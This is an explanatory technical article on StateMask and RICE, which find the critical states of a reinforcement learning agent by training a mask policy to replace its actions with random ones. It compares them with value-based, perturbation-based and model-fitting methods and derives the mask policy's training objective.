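# Learning Which States Matter to a Reinforcement Learning Agent by Replacing Its Actions with Random Ones

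## How a second policy finds the states that matter

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns to make a sequence of decisions by trial and error, without being shown the right moves. After each step the agent receives a number called the reward, and training adjusts its behaviour so that it collects more reward. Most current agents store what they learn in a deep neural network, and nobody can tell from the network's weights why the agent won one game and lost the next.

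One way to find the states that matter to a trained agent is to replace some of its actions with random ones and see which replacements lower its reward. *StateMask* (Cheng, Wu and colleagues, 2023) leaves the agent unchanged and trains a second policy, the mask policy, to choose the replacements. At every step, the mask policy decides whether the agent acts or a random action takes its place. It is trained to replace as many actions as it can while keeping the agent's total reward about the same. The few states in which it still lets the agent act count as critical. *RICE* (Cheng, Wu and colleagues, 2024) simplified the training and used the critical states to improve agents that had stopped getting better.

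### The basic terms, in Pong

In the video game Pong, two paddles hit a ball back and forth. StateMask uses a version in which the agent moves the right paddle and a rule-based program moves the left one. The agent earns 1 if the opponent misses the ball and 0 if the agent misses it, and the game ends after one point.

A *state* is the situation at one time step: where the ball is, which way it is flying, where the paddles stand. An *action* is something the agent can do there, in this case move up, move down or stay put. A *policy*, written $\pi$, gives the probability $\pi(a \mid s)$ of each action $a$ in state $s$. One run of the game from start to finish is an *episode*, and the *return* is the total reward of an episode. Researchers usually discount it, which means that a reward arriving $t$ steps into the episode counts for $\gamma^t$ times its size, with $\gamma$ a little below 1.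 The expected return of a policy is then

$$\eta(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t R(s_t, a_t)\right].$$

Discounting can change an agent's average return a good deal. The Pong agent that Cheng and colleagues trained for StateMask earned 0.906 on average, so it won about nine points in ten, but they reported an average discounted return of 0.20. Long rallies presumably explain the gap, since a point won after 150 steps counts for only 0.22 with $\gamma = 0.99$, the value they used when training the mask policy.

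Two further quantities describe how good a situation is and how good a move is. As Cheng, Yu and Xing (2025), in *A Survey on Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning*, define them, the value function $V^\pi(s)$ is the return to expect from state $s$ onwards when $\pi$ makes every decision, and the action-value function $Q^\pi(s,a)$ is the return to expect when the agent first takes action $a$, whatever $\pi$ would have preferred, and follows $\pi$ after that. The difference between them is the *advantage*:

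$$A^\pi(s,a) = Q^\pi(s,a) - V^\pi(s).$$

A negative advantage means that the action is worse than what the policy does on average in that state.

Suppose the agent has just hit the ball and it is flying to the left. For a few steps the paddle can go anywhere, because it cannot alter the ball's path and the opponent is unlikely to react to it. Every action has nearly the same action-value, so all the advantages are close to zero and random moves do no harm. A second later the ball is about to reach the right edge of the screen. The wrong movement will miss it, so that movement's advantage is strongly negative and a random move will often lose the point.

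Under the usual definition, which *Co-Activation Graph Analysis of Safety-Verified and Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2025) gives, a state is critical if the choice of action there has a large effect on the reward accumulated over the episode. A state can have a high value without being critical. In Pong, for example, the value function is highest once the ball has passed the opponent's paddle, when nothing the agent does will change the result.

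### Which pixels, or which moments

People who ask why an agent acted as it did may want to know which part of an observation led to a particular action, or which steps of an episode drove the episode's return.

Saliency maps show which parts of a frame an agent responds to. In *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents*, Greydanus and colleagues (2017) blurred one small patch of a game frame at a time and measured how much the policy's output changed. Blurring the ball in Pong makes the policy less certain of where the ball is, so the map highlights that patch. But the map doesn't show whether the agent's response affected the outcome. It would still highlight the ball if the ball's position switched the agent's action from "up" to "down" at a moment when both actions lead to the same result.

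Readers of such maps have tended to judge for themselves whether a moment affects the outcome. Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, collected claims that researchers had based on saliency maps of Atari agents. One claim was that a Pong map made sense because at that point "neither paddle can alter the outcome". That may well be true, but it came from the researcher's knowledge of the game, since blurring pixels in one frame does not test whether an action can change the outcome.

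Gozlan and Goldman (2026), in *SPOTting the Future*, still describe feature attribution, the family of methods that includes saliency maps, as confined to single time steps and unable to show how a decision affects later states. The survey by Cheng and colleagues similarly distinguishes feature-level explanations, which show what the agent responds to, from state-level explanations, which show which steps were critical to the outcome. The mask policy gives a state-level explanation. It scores each step but does not explain why the agent chose the action it did. Someone who wants both kinds of explanation can use the mask policy to find the critical step, then draw a saliency map for that frame.

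### The mask policy

The agent under explanation is the *target agent*, with policy $\pi$. Training the mask policy never changes it. At each step the target agent and the mask policy both receive the current state $s_t$. The target agent picks an action $a_t$ as it always would, and the mask policy, written $\tilde\pi$, outputs a single binary digit $m_t$. The action that reaches the game is

$$a_t^{\text{taken}} = \begin{cases} a_t & \text{if } m_t = 0,\\ a_{\text{random}} & \text{if } m_t = 1. \end{cases}$$

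A 0 keeps the agent's action $a_t$, and a 1 replaces it. StateMask draws the replacement uniformly from the agent's possible actions other than $a_t$. In Pong, a different action code may still produce the same movement, because the game accepts six codes but the paddle can do only three things.

The target agent and the mask policy acting together form the *masked agent*, $\bar\pi$. Its policy is a mixture:

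$$\bar\pi(a \mid s) = \tilde\pi(0 \mid s)\,\pi(a \mid s) + \tilde\pi(1 \mid s)\,u(a \mid s),$$

where $u$ is the distribution of replacement actions. The probability $\tilde\pi(0 \mid s)$ that the mask policy keeps the agent's action is the *importance score* of state $s$. (These symbols follow RICE. StateMask has $\pi$ and $\bar\pi$ the other way round, which trips up anyone who reads the two papers side by side.)

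Training a mask policy accounts for how replacements interact, which randomising a single step and measuring the damage over the rest of the episode would miss. One random paddle movement with the ball at midcourt is harmless, since the agent has time to recover. Twenty in a row may leave the paddle at the wrong end of the screen when the ball arrives, even though each would have seemed harmless when tested alone. Whether a replacement is safe therefore depends on what happens over the following steps, including how many of those actions the mask policy also replaces. Reinforcement learning suits this problem because it is designed for choices whose consequences appear later.

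Cheng and colleagues therefore treat the frozen target agent as part of the environment. The mask policy has only two actions. Action 0 keeps the target agent's action, and action 1 replaces it with a random one. In Pong, the mask policy never steers the paddle itself, but learns when random moves can replace the agent's with little effect on the return. Because the target agent does not change, its expected return $\eta(\pi)$ is a constant, so the *return gap* $|\eta(\pi) - \eta(\bar\pi)|$ depends only on the mask policy. Standard training algorithms then apply with little alteration.

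The same method applies to games with several players. StateMask explains one player at a time and holds the policies of all the others fixed, so opponents also become part of the environment.

The word "mask" has another use in reinforcement learning. *Narrowing Action Choices with AI Improves Human Sequential Decisions* (2025) describes *action masking* as filtering out invalid actions, such as moves the rules forbid, before the agent chooses. This helps an agent learn but doesn't explain a trained agent's behavior.

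### What access the method needs

Whoever trains the mask must be able to see what the agent observes and query its policy, which means giving it an observation and getting back an action. Cheng and colleagues assume no access to the network's weights or its value function. In RICE, they add that they don't need to know which algorithm trained the agent.

The StateMask experiments covered a range of agents, and the method didn't need access to the internals of any of them. The Pong agent was a neural network trained for the experiments. The agents for two games between simulated humanoids, one like wrestling and the other like football, were downloaded ready-made. The Connect 4 agent was a player in the style of AlphaZero, the board-game system that searches ahead before each move, and the StarCraft II agent was the bot that ships with the programming interface.

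The method requires a reward, because the mask policy learns from the return of the masked agent. Someone who has a trained agent but not the reward it was trained on has to supply another measure of success, and the method will then find the states that are critical for that measure.

Training also requires a simulator, because the random actions have to be carried out in the environment over many episodes. Recorded episodes are not enough, since the random actions lead to situations that the agent would never have entered on its own. StateMask acknowledges that forcing random actions may not be feasible where safety is at stake, but argues that developers who train agents for such settings typically have to build a simulator anyway. RICE gives Carla and MetaDrive, two simulators for autonomous driving, as examples. At this stage, the simulator only has to start an episode in the usual way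 and accept one action after another. It does not have to be able to jump to an arbitrary state, though some later uses of the critical states require this.

An agent that exists only in the physical world, with no adequate model of its surroundings, is out of reach.

### Which of the two sets should be small

A mask policy that always outputs 0 never replaces the agent's actions, so its return gap is zero. But it also marks every state as critical, so it doesn't show which states matter. Both papers therefore add a *sparsity pressure*, a term that favours replacing actions at more steps. StateMask requires the average output to stay at or above a minimum, and RICE gives a small bonus for every 1.

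The mask policy should output few zeros, which mark the critical states, and many ones, which mark the steps where a random action replaces the agent's. This reverses the usual pattern in machine learning, where a "sparse" output has few ones and many zeros. The share of steps marked with a one, called the *mask ratio*, should be high. If the policy replaces 80 per cent of the actions in a Pong rally and the agent still wins as often as before, this narrows the critical states to the remaining 20 per cent, whereas replacing only 5 per cent would rule out almost nothing.

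Code and papers also differ on whether a high mask output marks a state as important or unimportant. The StateMask network outputs the probability of replacing the action, so an output of 0.9 marks a state as unimportant, and the importance score is one minus the output. *MAGIC-MASK* (Maliha and Hougen, 2025) extends the method to several agents that learn together and reverses the convention: the agent keeps its own action when the mask's output is above a threshold of 0.5 and takes a random one when it is below. Anyone who reads a plot using the wrong convention will mistake the unimportant states for the important ones. Checking the output on a few frames of Pong, or any other game where the important states are obvious, will show which convention an implementation follows.

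### A three-decision example

Pong is too large to work through by hand. The following example is constructed for illustration, and no experiment lies behind it.

An agent faces three decisions in a fixed order, with two actions at each. The right action earns 0 at the first decision, 0.1 at the second and 1.0 at the third. The wrong action always earns nothing. There is no discounting. The agent is always right, so its return is 1.1. With only two actions available, a replacement that must differ from the agent's choice can only be the other one, and replacing the agent's action therefore costs 0, 0.1 and 1.0 respectively. (If the draw could also land on the agent's own action, the expected losses would be half as large.)

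At the first decision, the agent's expected return is 1.1 whether or not it errs, so the wrong action has an advantage of 0. At the second, an error lowers the expected return from 1.1 to 1.0, so the advantage is −0.1. At the third, an error lowers it from 1.0 to 0, so the advantage is −1.0.

A deterministic mask policy has eight possible sequences of outputs for the episode's three decisions. Each row shows one sequence, with 1 meaning "replace".

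| Outputs | Return of the masked agent | Return gap | Mask ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 0 | 1.1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1, 0, 0 | 1.1 | 0 | 1/3 |
| 0, 1, 0 | 1.0 | 0.1 | 1/3 |
| 1, 1, 0 | 1.0 | 0.1 | 2/3 |
| 0, 0, 1 | 0.1 | 1.0 | 1/3 |
| 1, 0, 1 | 0.1 | 1.0 | 2/3 |
| 0, 1, 1 | 0 | 1.1 | 2/3 |
| 1, 1, 1 | 0 | 1.1 | 1 |

The example is simpler than Pong because an error at one decision does not alter the next. The losses therefore add up, and testing the decisions one at a time would have given the same answer.

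Two rows of the table have no return gap, so only the sparsity pressure separates them. It favours the second, which replaces the first decision and marks the other two as critical. The fourth row marks only the third decision as critical, which lowers the return from 1.1 to 1.0, or by about 9 per cent. Whoever trains the mask has to judge whether that return is still "about the same".

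## Deciding whether to train a mask policy or use a simpler score

In the three-decision example, testing each decision on its own gave the same answer as the mask policy. In tasks like that, a simpler score will find the critical states with much less effort and without training a second policy. Simpler scores are less reliable when there are *joint effects*, which are losses that appear only when several actions change together. Some also require access to more than the agent's actions.

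### Scores from the agent's own values

Many agents learn an estimate of the action-value function $Q^\pi(s,a)$ during training. Anyone who has access to it can score a state by comparing the values of the available actions, with no further experiments. Amir and Amir (2018), in *HIGHLIGHTS*, subtract the worst from the best:

$$I(s) = \max_a Q^\pi(s,a) - \min_a Q^\pi(s,a).$$

One program uses the score to make short video summaries of an agent's behavior. It plays 50 games of Ms. Pac-Man, picks the five moments that the score ranks highest, and cuts a 40-step clip around each. In an experiment, 48 people watched summaries of two agents and chose the one they wanted to play on their behalf. Compared with random clips, these clips made the odds of choosing the better agent about three times as high, and a variant that avoids near-duplicate clips made them about five times as high. The score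 is probably enough for someone who only wants to show people how an agent behaves when a lot is at stake.

The weakness of scoring a state by its best action's return minus its worst's is that the score depends on the worst action even when a random choice would rarely pick it. Suppose an agent has ten actions. In one state, nine of them lead to a return of 1 and the tenth to 0. In another, one action leads to 1 and the other nine to 0. Both states score 1, although a random action would lead to 0 one time in ten in the first and nine times in ten in the second. Amir and Amir acknowledge this problem, and add that in domains with many actions an agent may never consider the worst one.

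Subtracting the average instead of the minimum deals with this. Huang, Bhatia and colleagues (2018), in *Establishing Appropriate Trust via Critical States*, call a state critical if

$$\max_a Q^\pi(s,a) - Q^\pi_{\text{avg}}(s) > t,$$

where $Q^\pi_{\text{avg}}(s)$ is the plain average of the action-values in state $s$ and $t$ a threshold that the user picks. The two ten-action states now score 0.1 and 0.9. If the target agent always takes its best action, the left-hand side is exactly the expected loss from one uniformly random action, so this is the value-based score closest in spirit to the mask policy.

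Huang and colleagues also give a version that needs only the policy's action probabilities, not values. It counts a state as critical if the policy's *entropy*, which measures how evenly it spreads probability over the actions, is below a threshold. This works badly on an ordinary agent, because training for return alone can make a policy nearly certain of its action everywhere, and then every state counts as critical. To avoid this, they trained their agents with soft actor-critic, an algorithm that rewards the agent for acting randomly where doing so would lose little return. They still found the value-based version more reliable, since a policy can raise its entropy by exploiting quirks of the environment. Low entropy is therefore weak evidence that a state matters to an agent someone else trained.

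All these scores depend on the agent's own estimates. In Amir and Amir's first experiment, participants clearly preferred the HIGHLIGHTS clips only for the best-trained of three agents. One explanation Amir and Amir offer is that the other two agents had less accurate action-values. Huang and colleagues deliberately use this dependence to let a prospective passenger see which states a self-driving car's policy treats as critical, and refuse the ride if those don't include red lights.

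Their first user study suggests that people do not easily notice missing critical states. They showed 72 participants hand-made sets of critical states from Pong, some of which contained errors. Reported trust fell significantly when the agent took a wrong action in a critical state, but not when a critical state was missing from the set.

Cheng and colleagues found that the value function does not always reflect how much a state matters to the final reward, and in their tests the mask beat the value-based scores. Even a perfect value function covers only one unusual action at a time, so a small gap shows only that the agent can repair a single error, not a series of them.

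### Training a new agent that acts only when it must

*Lazy-MDPs* (Jacq, Ferret and colleagues, 2022) gets around that limitation by changing the task the agent learns. (An MDP, or Markov decision process, is the standard description of a reinforcement learning task.) The agent gets one extra action, the lazy one, which lets a fixed *default policy*, often a uniformly random one, choose what to do at that step. Every other action incurs a penalty $\eta$, so the agent learns when to act as well as how.

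Whether it should act depends on what they call the *lazy gap*,

$$G_Q(s) = \max_a Q(s,a) - \mathbb{E}_{a \sim d}\left[Q(s,a)\right],$$

where $d$ is the default policy. They prove that an optimal agent takes control only in states where the gap exceeds $\eta$. With a uniformly random default, the second term is the plain average over actions, and the formula is the same as that of Huang and colleagues. The difference lies in $Q$. Here it comes from an agent that expects to hand over many later steps as well, and to pay for those it keeps, so the gap takes into account that later actions may also be random.

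One test case is a small grid world in which the agent has to pick up a key, open a door and reach a treasure. As $\eta$ increased from 0.008 to 0.05, the agent gave up control in more states, until it acted only near the treasure and where it had to pass from one room to the next. They also compared the lazy gap with two other measures on this task. The difference between the best and second-best values was about equally high in every state on the optimal path, and the difference between the best and worst values mostly depended on how near the reward was. Only the lazy gap singled out the key, the doors and the treasure.

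The method explains only the new agent, which may play quite differently from the one somebody wants to understand. On the Atari game Gravitar, the lazy agent reached almost the full score of a standard agent while controlling less than a tenth of the steps. This is good evidence that some policy can leave most steps to chance, but little evidence of which steps matter to an existing policy. Lazy-MDPs suit people who haven't trained their agent yet and can choose how to train it.

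Even so, the lazy agent's problem becomes nearly the same as the mask policy's if the target agent is frozen and "taking control" means only doing what the target agent would do. The penalty on control then serves as the sparsity pressure.

### Perturbing actions and counting the damage

Someone without access to values can instead run experiments on the agent, the simplest of which replaces one action at a time. In *Causal policy ranking*, McNamee and Chockler (2021) score a decision by the agent's expected return with its own action minus its expected return with a random action at that step, everything else unchanged. They tested this on twenty small mazes containing lava. To judge the ranking, they let the agent act only in the top-ranked states, used random actions elsewhere, and measured how much of the reward this recovered. They leave combinations of decisions to future work, so their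 score has the same limitation as a perfect value function.

Pouget, Chockler and colleagues (2020), in *Ranking Policy Decisions*, replace many actions in the same run. They borrow the technique from software testing, where engineers look for a bug by recording which lines of a program ran in the tests that failed. The procedure goes as follows:

1. Choose a *default action* to stand in for the agent's. The main experiments use "repeat the previous action".
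2. Choose a condition that makes a run a pass or a fail, such as a minimum reward.
3. Run the agent. The first time it enters a state, replace its action there with some fixed probability (0.2 for Atari games), and stick to that choice if the state comes up again.
4. After many runs, give a high score to states where replacement goes together with failure.

For step 4 they combine four formulas from the testing literature. One of them, Tarantula, amounts to $f/(f+p)$, where $f$ is the share of failing runs in which the state's action was replaced and $p$ is the same share among passing runs. Suppose the agent visits a state in 100 runs. Its action is replaced in 20 of them, and 18 of those fail. Of the other 80 runs, 20 fail. Then $f = 18/38$ and $p = 2/62$, so the state scores 0.94, whereas a state with no effect on the outcome would score 0.5. The paper's printed definitions count kept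 actions where the formula needs replaced ones. Taken literally, they would give this state 0.35 and put it near the bottom of the ranking, so when implementing the formula from the paper, it is worth checking on a simple case that important states score higher.

The method takes little compute. Ranking states in an Atari game took about half an hour on one server, using 500 or 1,000 runs (the paper gives both figures) of at most 600 steps each.

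The simpler score needs the same state to come up repeatedly, though, and raw game frames almost never recur. Pouget and colleagues therefore shrink each frame to 18 by 14 coarse grey pixels and treat frames that look alike at that resolution as one state. In several games this was not enough. In Boxing, three quarters of the states that came up when they tested the ranking had never appeared while they were building it. For Breakout they wrote a description containing only the ball and paddle positions, which reduced the share of steps the agent had to control from 54 to 41 per cent. A mask policy is a neural network and can generalise from one frame to similar ones, so it doesn't need a hand-designed description.

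Their results also show how much the choice of replacement action matters. They measured the share of steps the agent had to control to recover 90 per cent of its original performance, once when the replacement repeated the previous action and once when it was random.

| Environment | Repeat previous action | Random action |
|---|---|---|
| CartPole | 22% | 61% |
| Pong | 42% | 96% |
| Breakout | 54% | 95% |
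| Phoenix | 97% | 71% |
| Atlantis | 99% | 99% |

Pouget and colleagues conclude that the choice of default has no effect on their conclusions, and the difference was small in most games, but not in Pong. The 96 per cent is not a lower limit for Pong, since a better ranking might have needed fewer steps. A state is critical only relative to some alternative, and the alternative should fit the question. For a car, Pouget and colleagues suggest "continue driving forwards" as the default and "was there a crash?" as the condition, which would show which decisions prevent a crash compared with driving straight on. Someone training a mask policy could also use such a default in place of the random action.

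### Runs of random actions

A third kind of experiment randomises an unbroken stretch of steps. Grushin, Woods and colleagues (2024), in *Criticality and Safety Margins for Reinforcement Learning*, define the *true criticality* of time step $t$ as

$$c(t,n;\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}[R_\gamma] - \mathbb{E}_{\pi'(t,n)}[R_\gamma],$$

where $R_\gamma$ is the discounted reward from step $t$ onwards and $\pi'(t,n)$ is a policy that acts at random for $n$ steps from $t$ and like the target agent afterwards. The result is in units of reward, so a criticality of 2 in a game means an expected loss of two discounted points.

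Calculating the average loss exactly is infeasible for long stretches of random actions. With six actions and $n = 16$, there are about 2.8 trillion possible sequences, so Grushin and colleagues estimate the loss by sampling. They run the agent to step $t$, save the simulator's state, let the agent continue normally and record the reward. Then they repeatedly return to the saved state, take new random actions each time, and average the loss. *Safety Margins for Reinforcement Learning* (2023), a shorter account of the same approach, repeats the trials until the average is 95 per cent likely to be within 0.2 of the true value.

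They also stop each trial after $h$ steps. If changes in reward are spread evenly over time, this misses a fraction $\gamma^h$ of the loss, so 299 steps keep the error below 5 per cent for $\gamma = 0.99$. The assumption fails in games like StateMask's version of Pong, where the only reward comes at the end, so the safe choice there is to run each trial until the point is over.

Scoring states with random runs requires more of the simulator than a mask policy does. The simulator must either be able to return to a saved state or be deterministic, so that replaying the same actions from the start leads to the same state. Scoring many states also takes a lot of computation. An episode of 1,000 steps, with 100 trials per step and 299 steps per trial, takes about 30 million simulator steps, and the next episode takes as many again. A trained mask policy scores a new state with one pass through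 its network. For a dozen suspicious moments in one failed episode, however, random runs are better, because each result is a direct measurement and doesn't depend on training that might have gone wrong.

Grushin and colleagues use a quick score from the agent's outputs, like the value-based ones above, instead of the true criticality while an agent is running. To calibrate it, they compute both at many time steps and estimate the range of losses to expect at each level of the quick score. They then derive a *safety margin*, the number of random actions the agent can tolerate before there is a real chance (5 per cent in the shorter account) of losing more than a chosen amount. In the Atari game Beamrider, 47 per cent of the agent's losses fell within the lowest 5 per cent of safety margins. Someone who already has action-values and needs a live warning signal should probably start with this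 method.

Random runs pick up the joint effects of consecutive actions, but the method assigns any loss to the step where the run starts. In Pong, sixteen random actions that begin ten steps before the ball arrives may well lose the point. That early step then gets a high criticality even if its own action was irrelevant.

### Models fitted to recorded episodes

All the experiments above require a simulator. EDGE, which Guo and colleagues published in 2021, works from recorded episodes. According to Grushin and colleagues, it trains a separate model on many episodes to predict an episode's total reward, then analyses the model to find which actions influenced the prediction. They object that it has no statistical guarantee of accuracy. Cheng and colleagues add that the underlying statistical model performs poorly on long episodes, and that each new episode requires its own model.

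If a good Pong agent never misses the ball, recordings of its normal play contain no episode that shows how a miss affects the return, so no model fitted to them can learn that hitting the ball mattered. A model of this kind can still find steps where the agent's behaviour varied and the return varied with it, which makes it useful for an agent that fails fairly often. It may also be the only one of these options left when there is no simulator.

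*Why the Agent Made that Decision* (Zuo, Wang and colleagues, 2024) introduces VisionMask, which also trains a mask on top of a frozen agent. However, this mask covers input pixels and is trained to reproduce the agent's action, so VisionMask belongs with the saliency maps and does not show whether the action affected the return.

### When two tries are enough

A hypothetical example shows what a mask policy adds and where its result becomes ambiguous. An agent always gets two tries in a row at a task. It earns 1 at the end if at least one try succeeded and 0 if both failed. The agent's own actions always succeed, and replaced actions always fail.

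Replacing either action alone doesn't lower the agent's reward, because the other try succeeds, but replacing both lowers it by 1. A method that changes one action at a time during the agent's normal play gives both tries a score of zero, so someone who trusted it would conclude that nothing the agent does matters.

A mask policy is trained on the return after all its replacements, so it learns that it cannot replace everything. Suppose it can observe the full state, including whether the first try worked. These are its options once it replaces at least one action:

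| Mask policy | First try | Second try | Return | Steps replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the first try | Kept, succeeds | Replaced, fails | 1 | 1 of 2 |
| Keep the second try after a failure | Replaced, fails | Kept, succeeds | 1 | 1 of 2 |
| Replace both | Replaced, fails | Replaced, fails | 0 | 2 of 2 |

The first two are equally good, and so is any mixture of them. A mask policy may keep the first try with probability 0.3 or 0.8, and as long as it responds correctly to what happened, the return stays at 1 and it replaces exactly one step. The importance score of the first try can therefore be anything between 0 and 1, and training does not favor any of these values.

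The second option also marks as critical a state that never occurs in the agent's normal play, since the agent's first try never fails. When this mask is applied to a recording of the agent, it marks the first try as unimportant. The masked agent never reached the next state, a second try after a success, so the mask's output there is arbitrary. The recording may then appear to contain no critical step. Interpreting such a mask requires looking at episodes of the masked agent too.

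The ambiguity gets worse if the random draw can land on the agent's own action. Suppose a replaced action succeeds half the time. Keeping the first try still allows one replacement. Replacing the first try and keeping the agent's next action only if that try fails allows two replacements in half of the episodes and one in the other half, an average of 1.5, again with a return of 1. The sparsity pressure therefore favours this second mask, which is harder to read.

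Perturbing several states in the same run ranks both tries in the example high. Under Pouget and colleagues' procedure, with a replacement probability of 0.2 and a default action that always fails, 4 per cent of runs fail. The Tarantula score is 0.86 for the first try and 1 for a second try after a failure. This is arguably a fairer picture than either mask gives, but you can't tell from the scores that keeping one of the tries would have been enough. Pouget and colleagues found this kind of interaction between states in practice. Giving the agent back control of one more state sometimes lowered its reward, because it then reached states where its actions were still replaced by default ones.

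### Making the choice

A test that takes little compute can check whether joint effects matter for a given agent. It involves computing one of the simple scores, then replacing the actions at *all* of the lowest-ranked steps with random ones in the same episodes. If the return holds up, the simple score has already found a small set of states that is sufficient, and a mask policy could at best make that set smaller. If the return collapses, as it would with the two tries, either the score was inaccurate or the replacements interact, and training a mask policy is worth the effort. A mask policy is also better for scoring thousands of new states, or when the agent provides only its actions.

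| Method | Access needed | Cost | Joint effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best minus worst value (Amir and Amir) | Action-values | A few dozen episodes | No |
| Best minus average value, or low entropy (Huang and colleagues) | Action-values, or action probabilities | One evaluation per state | No |
| Lazy gap (Jacq and colleagues) | Simulator, reward, freedom to train a new agent | A full training run | Yes, but for the new agent |
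| One random action at a time (McNamee and Chockler) | Agent's actions, simulator, reward | Repeated runs for each decision | No |
| Many default actions per run (Pouget and colleagues) | Agent's actions, simulator, a pass condition, a way to group similar states | 500 to 5,000 runs | Partly, averaged into one score per state |
| Runs of random actions (Grushin and colleagues) | Agent's actions, reward, simulator with saved states or exact replay | Repeated runs for each time step | Only between consecutive steps |
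| EDGE | Recorded episodes and their returns | Fitting a model | Only if the recordings contain them |
| Mask policy (Cheng and colleagues) | Agent's actions, simulator, reward | One training run, then one evaluation per state | Yes, but several masks can be equally good |

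## Choosing between matching and maximising the agent's return

StateMask trains the mask policy to keep the masked agent's return as close as possible to the target agent's, so a return that is too high counts as an error just like one that is too low. RICE trains it to make the masked agent's return as high as possible. If random actions never beat the agent's own on average, the two objectives lead to much the same mask. They lead to different masks when the agent makes bad mistakes, which are often the reason someone wants an explanation.

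### Matching the return

StateMask minimises the return gap with PPO, which can raise an expected return, or lower it if the objective's sign is reversed, but cannot directly move it towards a given value. One workaround is to compare the two agents' returns before every update, then raise the masked agent's return if it is below the target agent's and lower it if it is above.

Cheng and colleagues rejected matching the target agent's return because the masked agent's return can oscillate around it. Suppose the target agent's return is 1.0 and each update moves the masked agent's return by 0.3. Starting from 0.9, the masked agent's return rises to 1.2, then falls back to 0.9, and the gap keeps alternating between 0.1 and 0.2. Shrinking the updates over time would dampen the swings, but Cheng and colleagues wanted a method in which no update can widen the gap.

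Write $\eta_{\text{old}}$ and $\eta_{\text{new}}$ for the masked agent's expected return before and after an update. The gap does not grow if

$$|\eta_{\text{new}} - \eta(\pi)| \le |\eta_{\text{old}} - \eta(\pi)|.$$

Squaring both sides and rearranging gives

$$(\eta_{\text{new}} + \eta_{\text{old}})(\eta_{\text{new}} - \eta_{\text{old}}) \le 2\eta(\pi)(\eta_{\text{new}} - \eta_{\text{old}}).$$

If the update raised the return, $\eta_{\text{new}} - \eta_{\text{old}}$ is positive, and dividing by it leaves $\eta_{\text{new}} + \eta_{\text{old}} \le 2\eta(\pi)$. It is therefore enough that

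$$\eta_{\text{old}} \le \eta_{\text{new}} \le 2\eta(\pi) - \eta_{\text{old}}.$$

The upper limit is as far above the target as $\eta_{\text{old}}$ is below it. With a target of 1.0 and an old return of 0.6, the new return may be anywhere from 0.6 to 1.4.

### From the interval to a training algorithm

The new return is unknown until the new mask policy has played many episodes, so the algorithm has to predict it. StateMask takes its prediction from Schulman, Levine and colleagues (2015), in *Trust Region Policy Optimization*, a forerunner of PPO:

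$$L(\tilde\pi) = \eta_{\text{old}} + \sum_s \rho_{\text{old}}(s) \sum_m \tilde\pi(m \mid s)\, A_{\text{old}}(s,m).$$

Here $\rho_{\text{old}}(s)$ is the expected discounted number of times the old masked agent visits state $s$. $A_{\text{old}}(s,m)$ is the advantage of the mask output $m$ (keep or replace) over the old mask policy's average in that state.

The prediction is accurate for small changes to the mask policy but can be badly wrong for large ones, because it assumes that the new mask policy leads to the same states as the old one. In the example of the agent with two tries, suppose the old mask policy keeps both. Replacing either try alone does not lower the return, so $L$ predicts a return of 1 for a mask policy that replaces both, although the true return is 0.

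Schulman and colleagues prove a limit on this error. It depends on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. If $D_{\max}$ is the divergence between the old and new mask policies in the state where they differ most, the true return is at most $C D_{\max}$ below the prediction, where

$$C = \frac{4\gamma}{(1-\gamma)^2}\,\max_{s,m}|A_{\text{old}}(s,m)|.$$

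Applying the same theorem with the sign of every reward reversed shows that the true return is also at most $C D_{\max}$ above it. StateMask's main theorem combines these bounds with the interval. The gap cannot grow if

$$L(\tilde\pi) - C D_{\max} \ge \eta_{\text{old}} \quad\text{and}\quad L(\tilde\pi) + C D_{\max} \le 2\eta(\pi) - \eta_{\text{old}}.$$

If the old return is 0.6, the target is 1.0 and the predicted new return is 0.8 with an error of at most 0.1, the new return is between 0.7 and 0.9 and the update is safe. With an error of up to 0.3, the new return could be as low as 0.5, and the theorem would no longer apply.

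The trouble is the size of $C$. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and a largest advantage of 0.1, $C$ is 3,960. Keeping the error below 0.01 would then limit an update to moving a keep probability of 0.5 by about 0.001. Schulman and colleagues point out that such steps are too small to be practical, and replace the penalty with a *trust region*, a fixed limit $\delta$ on how far the policy may move in one update. They also measure the divergence as an average over states instead of a maximum. StateMask follows them on both points and solves

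$$\max_{\tilde\pi} L(\tilde\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad L(\tilde\pi) \le 2\eta(\pi) - \eta_{\text{old}} - \delta, \quad \bar D \le \delta,$$

together with a minimum on the share of replaced steps. $\bar D$ is the average divergence.

To deal with the upper limit on $L$, StateMask uses a *Lagrange multiplier*, a number $\lambda \ge 0$ that sets the price of exceeding the limit. The mask policy maximises

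$$L(\tilde\pi) - \lambda\left(L(\tilde\pi) - 2\eta(\pi) + \eta_{\text{old}} + \delta\right),$$

which equals $(1-\lambda)L(\tilde\pi)$ plus terms that the mask policy cannot change. Training starts with $\lambda = 0$ and adjusts it after each update of the mask policy. If $L$ is above the limit, $\lambda$ rises, and if $L$ is below it, $\lambda$ falls or stays at zero.

With an old return of 0.6, a target of 1.0 and $\delta = 0.01$, the limit is 1.39. A prediction of 0.8 is well below this, so $\lambda$ stays at zero and the mask policy maximises the return. If the masked agent's return has overshot to 1.2, the limit drops to 0.79 while the prediction is still around 1.2, and $\lambda$ starts to rise. Once $\lambda$ passes 1, the factor $1-\lambda$ becomes negative and the next update pushes the return down.

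The final step replaces the trust region with PPO's *clipping*. Let $r_t$ be the probability that the new mask policy gives to the output it chose at step $t$, divided by the probability that the old one gave it. Each update maximises the average over the recorded steps of

$$\operatorname{sgn}(1-\lambda)\,\min\!\big(r_t A_t,\ \operatorname{clip}(r_t,\,0.8,\,1.2)\,A_t\big) + w\,\tilde\pi(1 \mid s_t),$$

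where $A_t$ is the estimated advantage of the output, $\operatorname{sgn}$ is 1 for a positive number and −1 for a negative one, and the last term is the sparsity pressure. In ordinary PPO, the minimum removes any reward for moving a probability more than 20 per cent in the favourable direction.

This protection fails in the printed formula when the sign is negative. Suppose that replacing an action has an advantage of −0.5 and the algorithm is set to lower the return, so it should replace more often. The first term is 0.6 at $r_t = 1.2$ and 1.0 at $r_t = 2$, so the update can still increase the term by raising the ratio further. Anyone implementing the method from the paper should instead multiply the advantage by the sign *before* taking the minimum, which keeps the term at 0.6 for any ratio above 1.2.

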